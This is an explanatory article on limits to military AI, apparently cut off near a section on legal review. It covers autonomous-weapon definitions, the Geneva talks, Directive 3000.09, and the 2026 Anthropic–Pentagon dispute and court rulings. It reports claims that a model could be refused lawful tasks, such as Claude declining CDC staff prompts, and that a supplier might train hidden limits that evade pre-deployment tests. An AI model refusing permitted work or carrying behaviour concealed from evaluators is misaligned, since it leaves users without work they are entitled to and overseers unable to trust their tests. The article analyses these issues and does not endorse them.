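# Limits on military uses of AI and the evidence about reliability

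## Military uses of AI and the kinds of limit placed on them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, guide weapons, sort intelligence and, more recently, write and plan. Governments, software suppliers and humanitarian campaigners disagree about whether some of these uses need restricting. Much of their disagreement is about how often the systems go wrong, how badly, and whether anyone has measured their reliability. The best-known disputes involve the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025), a few AI companies, and the states that negotiate weapons treaties in Geneva.

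Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, sort the systems that militaries call "AI" into types and argue that a criticism of one type does not always apply to another. They want policy debates to avoid the word as far as possible. That may be unrealistic, but three uses need to be distinguished.

### Three uses

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a fairly simple example. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes how it works in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). A crew launches the Harpy into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signals and dives on a match. If the radar stops emitting, the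 Harpy aborts. People decided beforehand that hostile radars were lawful targets, built the library and set how close a match had to be, but the weapon selects which radar to attack.

Comparing a signal with a library does not require machine learning. Anews explains in *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) that autonomy and AI are separate properties: some autonomous weapons use no AI, and many military drones are not autonomous, because a remote operator makes every decision about force.

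A decision-support system proposes targets, plans or assessments, and a person then decides. For example, software might scan a day of drone footage and list one vehicle as a probable rocket launcher. An officer then examines the entry and decides whether to order a strike. This check of a machine's recommendation before anyone uses force is called human review. Militaries have had such computer aids since the 1970s, when programmers wrote the rules by hand; newer ones learn patterns from data. MetaConstellation, a product of the US software company Palantir, combines satellite, radar and acoustic data with social media posts, tracks vehicles and structures in images, and alerts users when conditions they have set are met. Some of this description comes from Palantir itself, and Wood and colleagues warn that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without checking it.

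A language model is an AI model, trained mainly on text, that answers questions, plans and acts through software. The most advanced are called frontier models. A staff officer might ask a language model to summarize 200 intercepted messages and suggest possible responses. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models for research, document work and the analysis of images and video.

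These categories overlap, since a language model can be part of a targeting tool as well as an office tool. They differ most in what can stop an error before it has consequences. A Harpy that misreads a signal strikes the wrong thing. When a decision-support system marks the wrong vehicle, the reviewing officer may catch the mistake, unless the officer is swayed by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have prompted doubt. If a language model invents a detail in a summary, the detail may pass through several documents before it affects a decision about force, and by then nobody may remember where it came from. A good test result for one of these uses is therefore weak evidence of reliability in the others.

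### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at its best or on average. One common measure of capability is the hardest task that a system completes half the time. Reliability is how consistently a system does what its users intend under stated conditions, including how often and how badly it fails.

A system can be highly capable but unreliable. For example, a translation app might turn a Portuguese lease into fluent English in two seconds, which very few people could do, but omit the word "not" once every forty pages. Nobody should sign a lease based on its translation. The measure of capability just mentioned doesn't establish reliability either, because a system that completes a task half the time also fails it half the time. A rising score shows that systems can complete harder tasks, but not that anyone can depend on the results.

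A statement about reliability means little without the conditions it applies to. A smoke alarm, which is a simple device, works dependably for years in a hallway but goes off every morning if it is placed above a toaster. For a military system, the operating conditions are the terrain, weather, enemy behaviour and tasks that its testing covered.

A targeting system can be wrong in two ways, with very different consequences. It can mark a civilian lorry as a launcher, or it can miss a real launcher. The false positive rate is the share of things that are not targets which a system wrongly marks as targets. A claim that a system is "95 per cent accurate" omits both the test conditions and the kind of error, which a commander would most need to know.

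Diplomats and lawyers usually pair reliability with predictability, but a weapon can be reliable without being predictable. A Harpy that never misread a signal would be extremely reliable at hitting hostile radars. The crew who launched it still might not know which radar it would hit, or when.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition given above has wide support. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article on the law of armed conflict, finds variations of it used by the Pentagon, the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war. The article also points out that the definition is broad. It covers guns, in use since the 1970s, that defend ships by firing automatically at incoming missiles, and on some readings it also covers naval mines.

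Other governments have set a much higher threshold for autonomy. In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence described autonomous systems as able to understand "higher level intent and direction", a standard that *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* treats as close to general artificial intelligence. France has used the term for weapons that can change their own rules of operation. Probably no weapon now in service meets either description, so a government that adopted one of them could support a complete ban on autonomous weapons without giving up any weapon it has.

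The US definition is closer to the common core, but its boundaries are still odd. It includes weapons that a person supervises and can override. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical*, it excludes "fire-and-forget" bombs, remotely flown drones, and loitering munitions (weapons that circle over an area before striking) when they are only waiting for a good moment to hit a target that a person has already picked. The same hardware can also fall under more than one Pentagon definition. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* gives the example of C-RAM, a defence against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, whose classification depends on the mode in which its crew runs it. A limit on a type of weapon may therefore need to specify an operating mode instead.

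A Group of Governmental Experts (the GGE on LAWS) has made the longest effort to agree on a wording. It meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members argued for two years over the verb "identify". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, quotes a draft that covered weapons able to "select and engage a target". The December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) required the weapon to "identify, select, and engage" a target.

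If the definition covers only weapons that identify, select and engage targets alone, an army could give a person some nominal part in identification and claim that its weapon falls outside the rules. Sari raises a more basic objection to the word "identify" in his Lieber Institute article. He argues that no machine identifies targets entirely by itself, because people write the profile against which the weapon compares what it senses. He would return to "select and engage" and treat identification as part of selection. The Group kept all three verbs in the text it adopted in September 2026.

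The Group's chair tried to close some of the gaps in the wording. According to an automatic UN transcript of 4 September 2026, he told delegates that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of the purpose it was designed for, and that the Group had considered proposals to include that purpose but had not adopted them. He also said that if the personnel behind an attack choose a particular enemy formation in advance, they, rather than the weapon, have selected the target. If they choose only a class of object, such as tanks, and the weapon selects which ones to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous. Under this reading, the definition clearly covers the Harpy.

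The word "lethal" in the official title of the talks is also in dispute. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants it removed and wants the definition as a whole kept broad. A broad definition would not by itself ban the weapons it covers, because negotiators would still have to decide which of them states may not use and which they may use under rules. Weapons outside the definition would not be subject to any of these rules. A state that dislikes a proposed rule can therefore argue for a narrower definition instead of opposing the rule directly, and get much the same result with less attention.

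Definitions of autonomous weapons based on selecting and engaging targets exclude decision-support systems and language models, because a person formally makes the decision. A treaty using such a definition would not restrict an officer who approves targets from a computer-generated list, however briefly the officer looks at each entry.

### Who sets the limits, and in what form

A use restriction is a rule in a law, directive, treaty or contract that forbids a use or sets conditions on it. Who writes the rule largely determines how widely it applies and how easily someone can undo it.

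A legislature can pass a law that binds the defence ministry and all its suppliers at once and stays in force until the legislature changes it. Legislatures have been slow to do this. As of 2021, for example, US law did not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons.

Defence ministries also restrict themselves. The main US example is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. As Lawfare explains, the directive bans no weapons and only identifies which ones need an extra round of formal review, though many people, including some in the Pentagon, believe it bans certain weapons. A ministry can also rewrite its own directive without a vote in parliament.

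Treaties bind only the states that join them, and the convention in Geneva makes decisions by consensus. In November 2026 its members gave themselves two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and left open whether it would be legally binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

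Suppliers set limits through their terms of sale, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, did when it refused to drop its restrictions on military use. Such terms cover only that company's products, and a ministry may be able to buy from a competitor. By contrast, an "any lawful use" clause in a contract lets the Pentagon use a supplier's model for anything the law allows. Any further limits must then come from legislatures, ministries and treaty negotiators, and where they have written no rule, only the general law applies.

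Limits also differ in form, which determines how much difference better evidence of reliability would make. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a commentary on the July 2026 draft of the Geneva text, contains an example of each form.

| Form | Example | Effect of better reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | No autonomous weapon that the presence of a person triggers (ICRC proposal) | None while the ban stands |
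| Condition | Autonomous weapons may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships (ICRC proposal) | None on the rule, though it might weaken the case for it |
| Required human decision | People must exercise judgement and control over the weapon (July draft) | Depends on why the rule demands a person |
| Testing threshold | Testing must include realistic and varied environments, and targeting functions must be adequately predictable and reliable (July draft) | A system that passes has met the limit |

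The reasons for a limit do not always match its form. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people applies however well they work, but part of its argument is about error. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk to civilians, or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Its proposed condition on targets has a similar basis. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be back in ordinary use by the time a weapon reaches it, but a tank does not change in this way. The July draft also prohibited weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as international humanitarian law (the law that governs conduct in war) requires. This prohibition is worded as a ban, but in practice it works much like a test that a weapon could pass.

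Of these limits, a required human decision can be interpreted most broadly. It can mean that a person approves each strike, that a person watches and can stop the weapon, or that people set the targets, area and duration before launch and take no further part. Turkey told the UN meeting that it did not read the text's references to human control and judgement as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, while other states accepted the same wording although they hoped for more.

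The final negotiations weakened testing thresholds the most. The adopted text no longer refers to predictability or reliability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which attributes this to late changes that Russia, the United States and certain other states insisted on.

### The two claims

People who favour limits argue that nobody yet understands the capabilities and risks of current AI systems well enough to trust them with some military uses, especially using force without a human decision. They want governments and suppliers to rule out those uses until evidence shows that the systems are reliable in the conditions where soldiers would use them.

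Their opponents argue that national security cannot wait for such evidence, because rivals are adopting the same technology and an armed force that holds back may lose lives or wars as a result. They add that elected governments, which answer to voters for a country's defence, should decide which lawful uses are acceptable, rather than the companies that sell the software.

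## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over two restrictions in a software contract, and the dispute became a test of whether a supplier can limit what a military does with its AI. Anthropic defended one of the restrictions by arguing that its models were not reliable enough. The Pentagon eventually made a reliability argument too, saying that a commander cannot depend on a model whose maker may have trained it to refuse. Two federal courts, applying different statutes, have since reached opposite results in ruling on how the Pentagon treated Anthropic.

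### The contract and the "any lawful use" demand

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest public account of what followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which draws on emails, memos and contract terms from both sides. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

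Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some kinds of intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing this policy. It could not see the military's prompts, so it would probably never have known if an officer had broken the rules, and it could not alter or shut down a model after the Pentagon had deployed it.

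In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in a new AI strategy, which ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, kept exchanging draft language with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, until early March.

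Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats seem hard to justify together, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

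### Amodei's two reasons

Amodei responded on 26 February with his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he refused to drop either restriction, giving a different reason for each.

Amodei's main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that AI is not yet reliable enough. He wrote that partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, are vital, and that fully autonomous ones may prove critical to national defence too. But he said today's frontier systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that Anthropic would not knowingly sell a product that endangered soldiers and civilians. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable,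 but it had not accepted. Better evidence of reliability could remove this objection, at least in large part. However, Amodei also wrote that fully autonomous weapons need oversight and "proper guardrails, which don't exist today", and a more reliable model would not provide those by itself.

Amodei publicly argued that mass domestic surveillance is wrong in itself, calling it "incompatible with democratic values". He pointed out that current law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. A more reliable model would do this better, so greater reliability strengthens his objection. In the negotiating emails, Anthropic also raised a concern about error, warning that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

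Amodei's statement gave no error rate, test result or threshold that a model would have to reach to support his case on weapons, so a reader cannot tell how far short Claude falls or what would change the company's mind. In an email to Michael on 15 January, he had explained that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic is probably better placed than anyone to know how Claude fails, and the claim may well be right, but it was published as an expert assertion without measurements to support it.

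### The Pentagon's answer

The Pentagon's reply was mostly about who decides what its AI tools can safely do. The judge summarized the Pentagon as claiming that it, not a private company, must make that decision, in the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* issued in March by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth posted that the Pentagon must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He ordered the supply chain designation and declared that no firm doing business with the military could do any business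 with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute gave him the power to impose this wider boycott.

Michael gave the formal reasoning in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic's terms restricted the military beyond what the law required and so amounted to an operational veto. He also claimed that the company had asked for an approval role in operational decisions, had turned hostile in the press, and had questioned the use of Claude during an active operation. In the technical part of the memo, he wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a battle, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

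Several of these points were weak. The "approval role" was Michael's description of a meeting on 4 December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two restrictions. The questioning during an operation was a remark by an unnamed executive to a software vendor, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Anthropic also submitted evidence that it cannot access a deployed model, and the government did not rebut it.

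A better argument for the government's position is that a headquarters that relies on a language model for planning can't wait for a company's lawyers to approve an exception during a missile attack. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, similarly wrote that the military needs full access to any model it integrates into sensitive systems, and that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD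 Blacklisting*.

The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two statutes, and Anthropic received the letters the next day. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei told customers that the designation covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

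### What the rivals accepted

The Pentagon had alternatives to Anthropic. It had launched GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini, then added OpenAI's ChatGPT, and in January 2026 Hegseth announced that xAI's Grok would join them. His strategy that month required the "any lawful use" clause in any such contract, and he told Anthropic that its competitors had not asked for similar limits.

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon. The extracts OpenAI published allow the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes. They prohibit the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This resembles Anthropic's restriction but is much weaker in practice. Anthropic wanted a prohibition that would hold whatever the Pentagon's policy was, whereas the Pentagon can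 change OpenAI's limit by rewriting its own directives.

In an internal memo that the technology publication The Information obtained, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was writing about a direct competitor on the day he lost the customer, so his judgment warrants some skepticism. But the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* includes a brief supporting Anthropic that employees of OpenAI and Google signed in their personal capacities.

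### The California ruling

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes. In San Francisco it challenged Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under section 3252 of the federal code on the armed forces. Congress passed that provision in 2010 to keep hostile actors from tampering with military computer systems. Its definition of a supply chain risk covers the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage such a system, plant harmful functions in it or otherwise subvert it.

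Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally blocked all three measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that section 3252 is about covert acts, whereas Anthropic had taken an open position on contract terms, and that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or bargaining stubbornly. She also found that Hegseth had failed to explain, as the statute requires, why less drastic steps would not work. The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the changeover.

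Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking publicly. She did not believe this, because the same restrictions had been in force for two years while the Pentagon granted the company clearances and praised its work. The record contains no mention of a supply chain risk before the dispute reached the newspapers. Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Since April, officials had also been discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, which would be strange if they suspected the company of sabotage. Lin also held that the government violated the Fifth Amendment by penalizing the company without first giving it notice and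 a chance to respond.

By the summer the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation and argued instead that a future model might have hidden flaws. Lin answered in her ruling that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each model before deployment, using prompts that imitate its intended uses, and that the government had offered no evidence that this testing would miss a planted vulnerability. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

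Lin cancelled the designation, made her injunction permanent and refused even a short administrative stay, according to the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). She did not order the Pentagon to use Claude, and nobody disputed that it could choose another supplier.

### The appeals court ruling

The other designation rested on section 4713 of the federal procurement code, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security. Challenges to the designation go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case, partly because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

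Much of the difference between the rulings comes from the wording of the statutes. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that the words around "manipulate" show that it must imply bad intent. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, disagreed and held that training a model not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulating its design and operation. On this reading, the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the opinion as quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

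The two courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for its views on AI policy. Lin had found retaliation based on the same posts and much the same chronology. Her explanation seems to fit the timing better, particularly that of Michael's 4 March email. But the timing does not settle the matter, because a government that regarded the clause as essential would also have acted once its deadline passed.

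Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the 2018 law to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and did not have in mind an American company openly building safety restrictions into its products. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she warned that a contractor must now agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

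Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said that the decision "completely validates the Department's position". Michael wrote that soldiers would sleep better knowing that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command".

### When a refusal counts as a failure

The majority reasoned that a model's refusal can be a reliability problem. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" as expected.

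This is consistent with Lin's finding that Anthropic could not enforce its policy by technical means, because the two judges were describing different moments. Anthropic decides what Claude learns to do and to decline before delivering it, but has no control over it once it is running on a military network. During the litigation, the government's case shifted from what Anthropic could do after deployment to what it could do before delivery. Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign* quotes Anthropic's complaint that Hegseth had abandoned a "demonstrably false premise" and now claimed that the company might secretly train limits into the model that the Pentagon's tests would not catch.

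The court's concern is sound as a point about reliability. A reliable system does what its users intend, and a system that refuses a lawful order fails to do that, however good its maker's motives. If a ship's defences depend on software to rank incoming threats and the software refuses, the crew may die, just as they might if a bug had stopped it. Measurements of the reliability of military AI should therefore count refusals as well as wrongful strikes. The harm from each kind of error varies greatly with the task. When a weapon is searching a town for targets, wrongly declining to fire will often do less harm than wrongly firing.

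The evidence that Claude would refuse was thin. The court relied partly on past refusals of government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out. The government's main example in the California case came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude declined some of the staff's prompts. The staff were using the ordinary commercial version, not Claude Gov, which was built for national security customers. The episode shows that Claude sometimes refuses, but it is poor evidence of how often a military version would refuse, or on what tasks. The Pentagon could have measured both by running its own prompts.

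The majority also cited the earlier disagreement about whether the contract permitted Claude's use in an overseas operation, which it thought had left the Pentagon unsure how the model would perform. But an "any lawful use" clause removes uncertainty only about what the contract allows, not about what the model will do. Every large supplier trains its models to decline some requests, and agreeing to the clause does not change that training. A commander would still have to test Gemini or ChatGPT to find out how often they would refuse a lawful order.

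The Pentagon's later argument also creates a problem for the Pentagon, because tests that might miss a limit a supplier had trained into a model might also miss other unwanted behaviour, including the kind of error that worried Amodei. The two problems differ somewhat, since a supplier can design a hidden limit to evade the tests, whereas ordinary errors should turn up in a large enough sample. Even so, both sides based their arguments on the fact that nobody can fully inspect a language model's behaviour in advance. Anthropic concluded that the military should not yet give such a model control of a weapon, while the Pentagon concluded that it should not buy a model from a company it distrusts.

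Neither court ruled on whether Claude or any other model is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Lin asked whether the government had punished a critic and exceeded its powers, and the D.C. Circuit asked whether a supplier's restrictions could count as a risk under the 2018 law. Both courts could answer these questions without data on how often the models make errors.

### Rehearing and removal

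On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor. It also argues that Hegseth bypassed the law's notice requirements, that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions on due process, and that the majority ignored plain evidence of retaliation. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the petition.

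On 18 November, the government opposed rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, with the petition still undecided, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse's evidence was that the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, which is a small sample for such a prediction.

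Meanwhile, the Pentagon kept removing Claude. In early March its chief information officer had given every office 180 days to take Anthropic's products off its systems, and had applied the ban to contractors' defence work too. The California injunction did not stop the removal because it did not cover the designation under section 4713. In September the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Palantir's Maven Smart System. Civilian agencies can still buy them. The separation may have been incomplete. Lin cited news reports from April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to deploy Mythos.

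### How much a supplier's contract can limit

Anthropic's restrictions were narrow from the start. They did not cover decision-support systems, so they left most of the military's actual uses of Claude unaffected. In June, Bloomberg asked Amodei about a strike that hit a school in Minab during the Iran war. He said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that such a use would not have crossed either of the company's lines. His answer also shows how little a supplier can see of how its customer uses its product. If nobody can check whether the customer keeps its promises, the supplier has to rely on the customer's good faith, and by the end of February neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon had much confidence in the other's good faith.

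The larger weakness of a company's prohibition is that the buyer can switch to another supplier. Once the Pentagon had replaced Claude with models from companies that accepted its clause, Anthropic's prohibition on autonomous warfare no longer applied to any model the Pentagon was using. The refusal may still have had some practical effect. The Pentagon lost a model that was already in use on classified networks, and a disagreement that would otherwise have stayed private became public. But the refusal probably did not keep language models in general out of any weapon.

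A supplier that insisted on a limit could already expect to lose the contract. Since the D.C. Circuit's decision, it may also lose the right to supply other defence contractors for their Pentagon work, even if no one suspects it of bad intent. A later article in the National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*, warns that the government could use the 2018 law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational requirements. Lin's ruling still offers some protection against wider reprisals, such as a boycott across the whole economy, but it does not protect a company's place in the defence market.

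The majority's reasoning may also affect how companies build their models, because the majority saw training as the source of the risk. A supplier that wants military business now has a reason to remove refusals that the Pentagon might dislike, even though some of them probably guard against error. An impatient user would sometimes see a model as uncooperative when it declines to act on a garbled or ambiguous instruction.

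Congress could still impose the limit on weapons that Anthropic wanted. For example, it could prohibit language models from selecting and attacking targets without human approval, or require them to pass a specified test first. An "any lawful use" clause would not override such a law, and suppliers would not have to risk their business to defend the limit.

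## United States rules on testing and approval

Without such a law, the main American limit on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023 (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023). The new version is 24 pages, up from 15, but experts told Breaking Defense that it mostly turned a vague review process into a clear procedure and added no major new limits. The directive requires evidence at several points before a weapon reaches a military unit, and officials have a lot of room to decide how much is enough.

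### Which weapons need senior review

The directive covers autonomous weapons and also "semi-autonomous" ones, which attack only targets that a person has selected. Weapons of both kinds must go through testing and must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon also needs the approval of three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding, unless it falls under an exemption. The exemptions cover:

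- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- autonomous weapons that defend bases, or ships, aircraft and vehicles with people aboard, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous;
- autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as a microwave beam that stalls an engine.

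The two defensive exemptions apply only if the weapon attacks objects rather than people and an operator can stop it. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles is a clear example. Its crew may have only seconds to react, and a civilian object is unlikely to approach at the speed of a missile.

The directive's exclusions include cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones and any system that is not a weapon. The last exclusion probably covers language models and decision-support systems, so the testing rules don't apply to most of what the military did with Claude or now does with its replacements.

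Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends partly on how the military intends to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril. The Altius can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Used that way, it counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. The directive forbids commanders to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that would require review unless they first get approval. This safeguard relies on procedure, since the hardware may already be able to operate autonomously.

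It is also hard to define what counts as a target that a person has selected. The directive draws much the same line as the chair of the Geneva talks: an operator may select a "specific target group", such as one formation of tanks, but not a whole class of target. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether drones that then search the area for individual tanks are still attacking the group that the operator chose.

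### What the officials must verify

All three officials must approve at each stage. The table gives the main things they have to verify.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
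| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and doctrine allow it |
| Reliability | Plans exist to establish it under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests have assessed it under those conditions |
| Unintended behaviour | The weapon breaks off or asks the operator if it cannot stay within the intended time and area | Engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct it |
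| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches ten square kilometres for tanks and attacks any it finds. At the first stage, officials would review a design and a test plan. At the second, they would review test results, which must give "sufficient confidence" that the drone works as expected against an enemy who adapts. Finding tanks parked in an open desert would not be enough, because a real enemy would use netting, decoys and jamming. The officials would also have to consider how the drone's design and the plan for using it account for risks to things that are not targets, such as a farmer's tractor.

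Testing continues after initial operational tests. The service that owns the weapon must monitor changes in its design and surroundings, and engineers must retest the software when they alter it. The weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside what officials approved. This matters for software that learns from data, because engineers may retrain it every time the enemy changes its camouflage. The directive does not define how much change requires a new review, and a broadly worded approval would allow many changes without one.

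In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver clause covers the approvals and the items officials must verify. Read literally, it does not remove the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality, though in practice an urgently needed weapon may get little testing.

Outsiders know little about how often the Pentagon has used this process. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that in 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through senior review under the 2012 version. In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to tell campaigners whether any had. The Pentagon may have had no weapon that needed the review, or it may have kept the reviews secret. Either way, no public record shows how strictly officials apply their tests.

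Congress has since required more disclosure to its committees. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary to notify them within 30 days of any change to the directive, and the 2025 act requires an annual report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act added a requirement to notify Congress of waivers. None of these provisions bans a weapon or sets a test that it must pass.

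### The legal review

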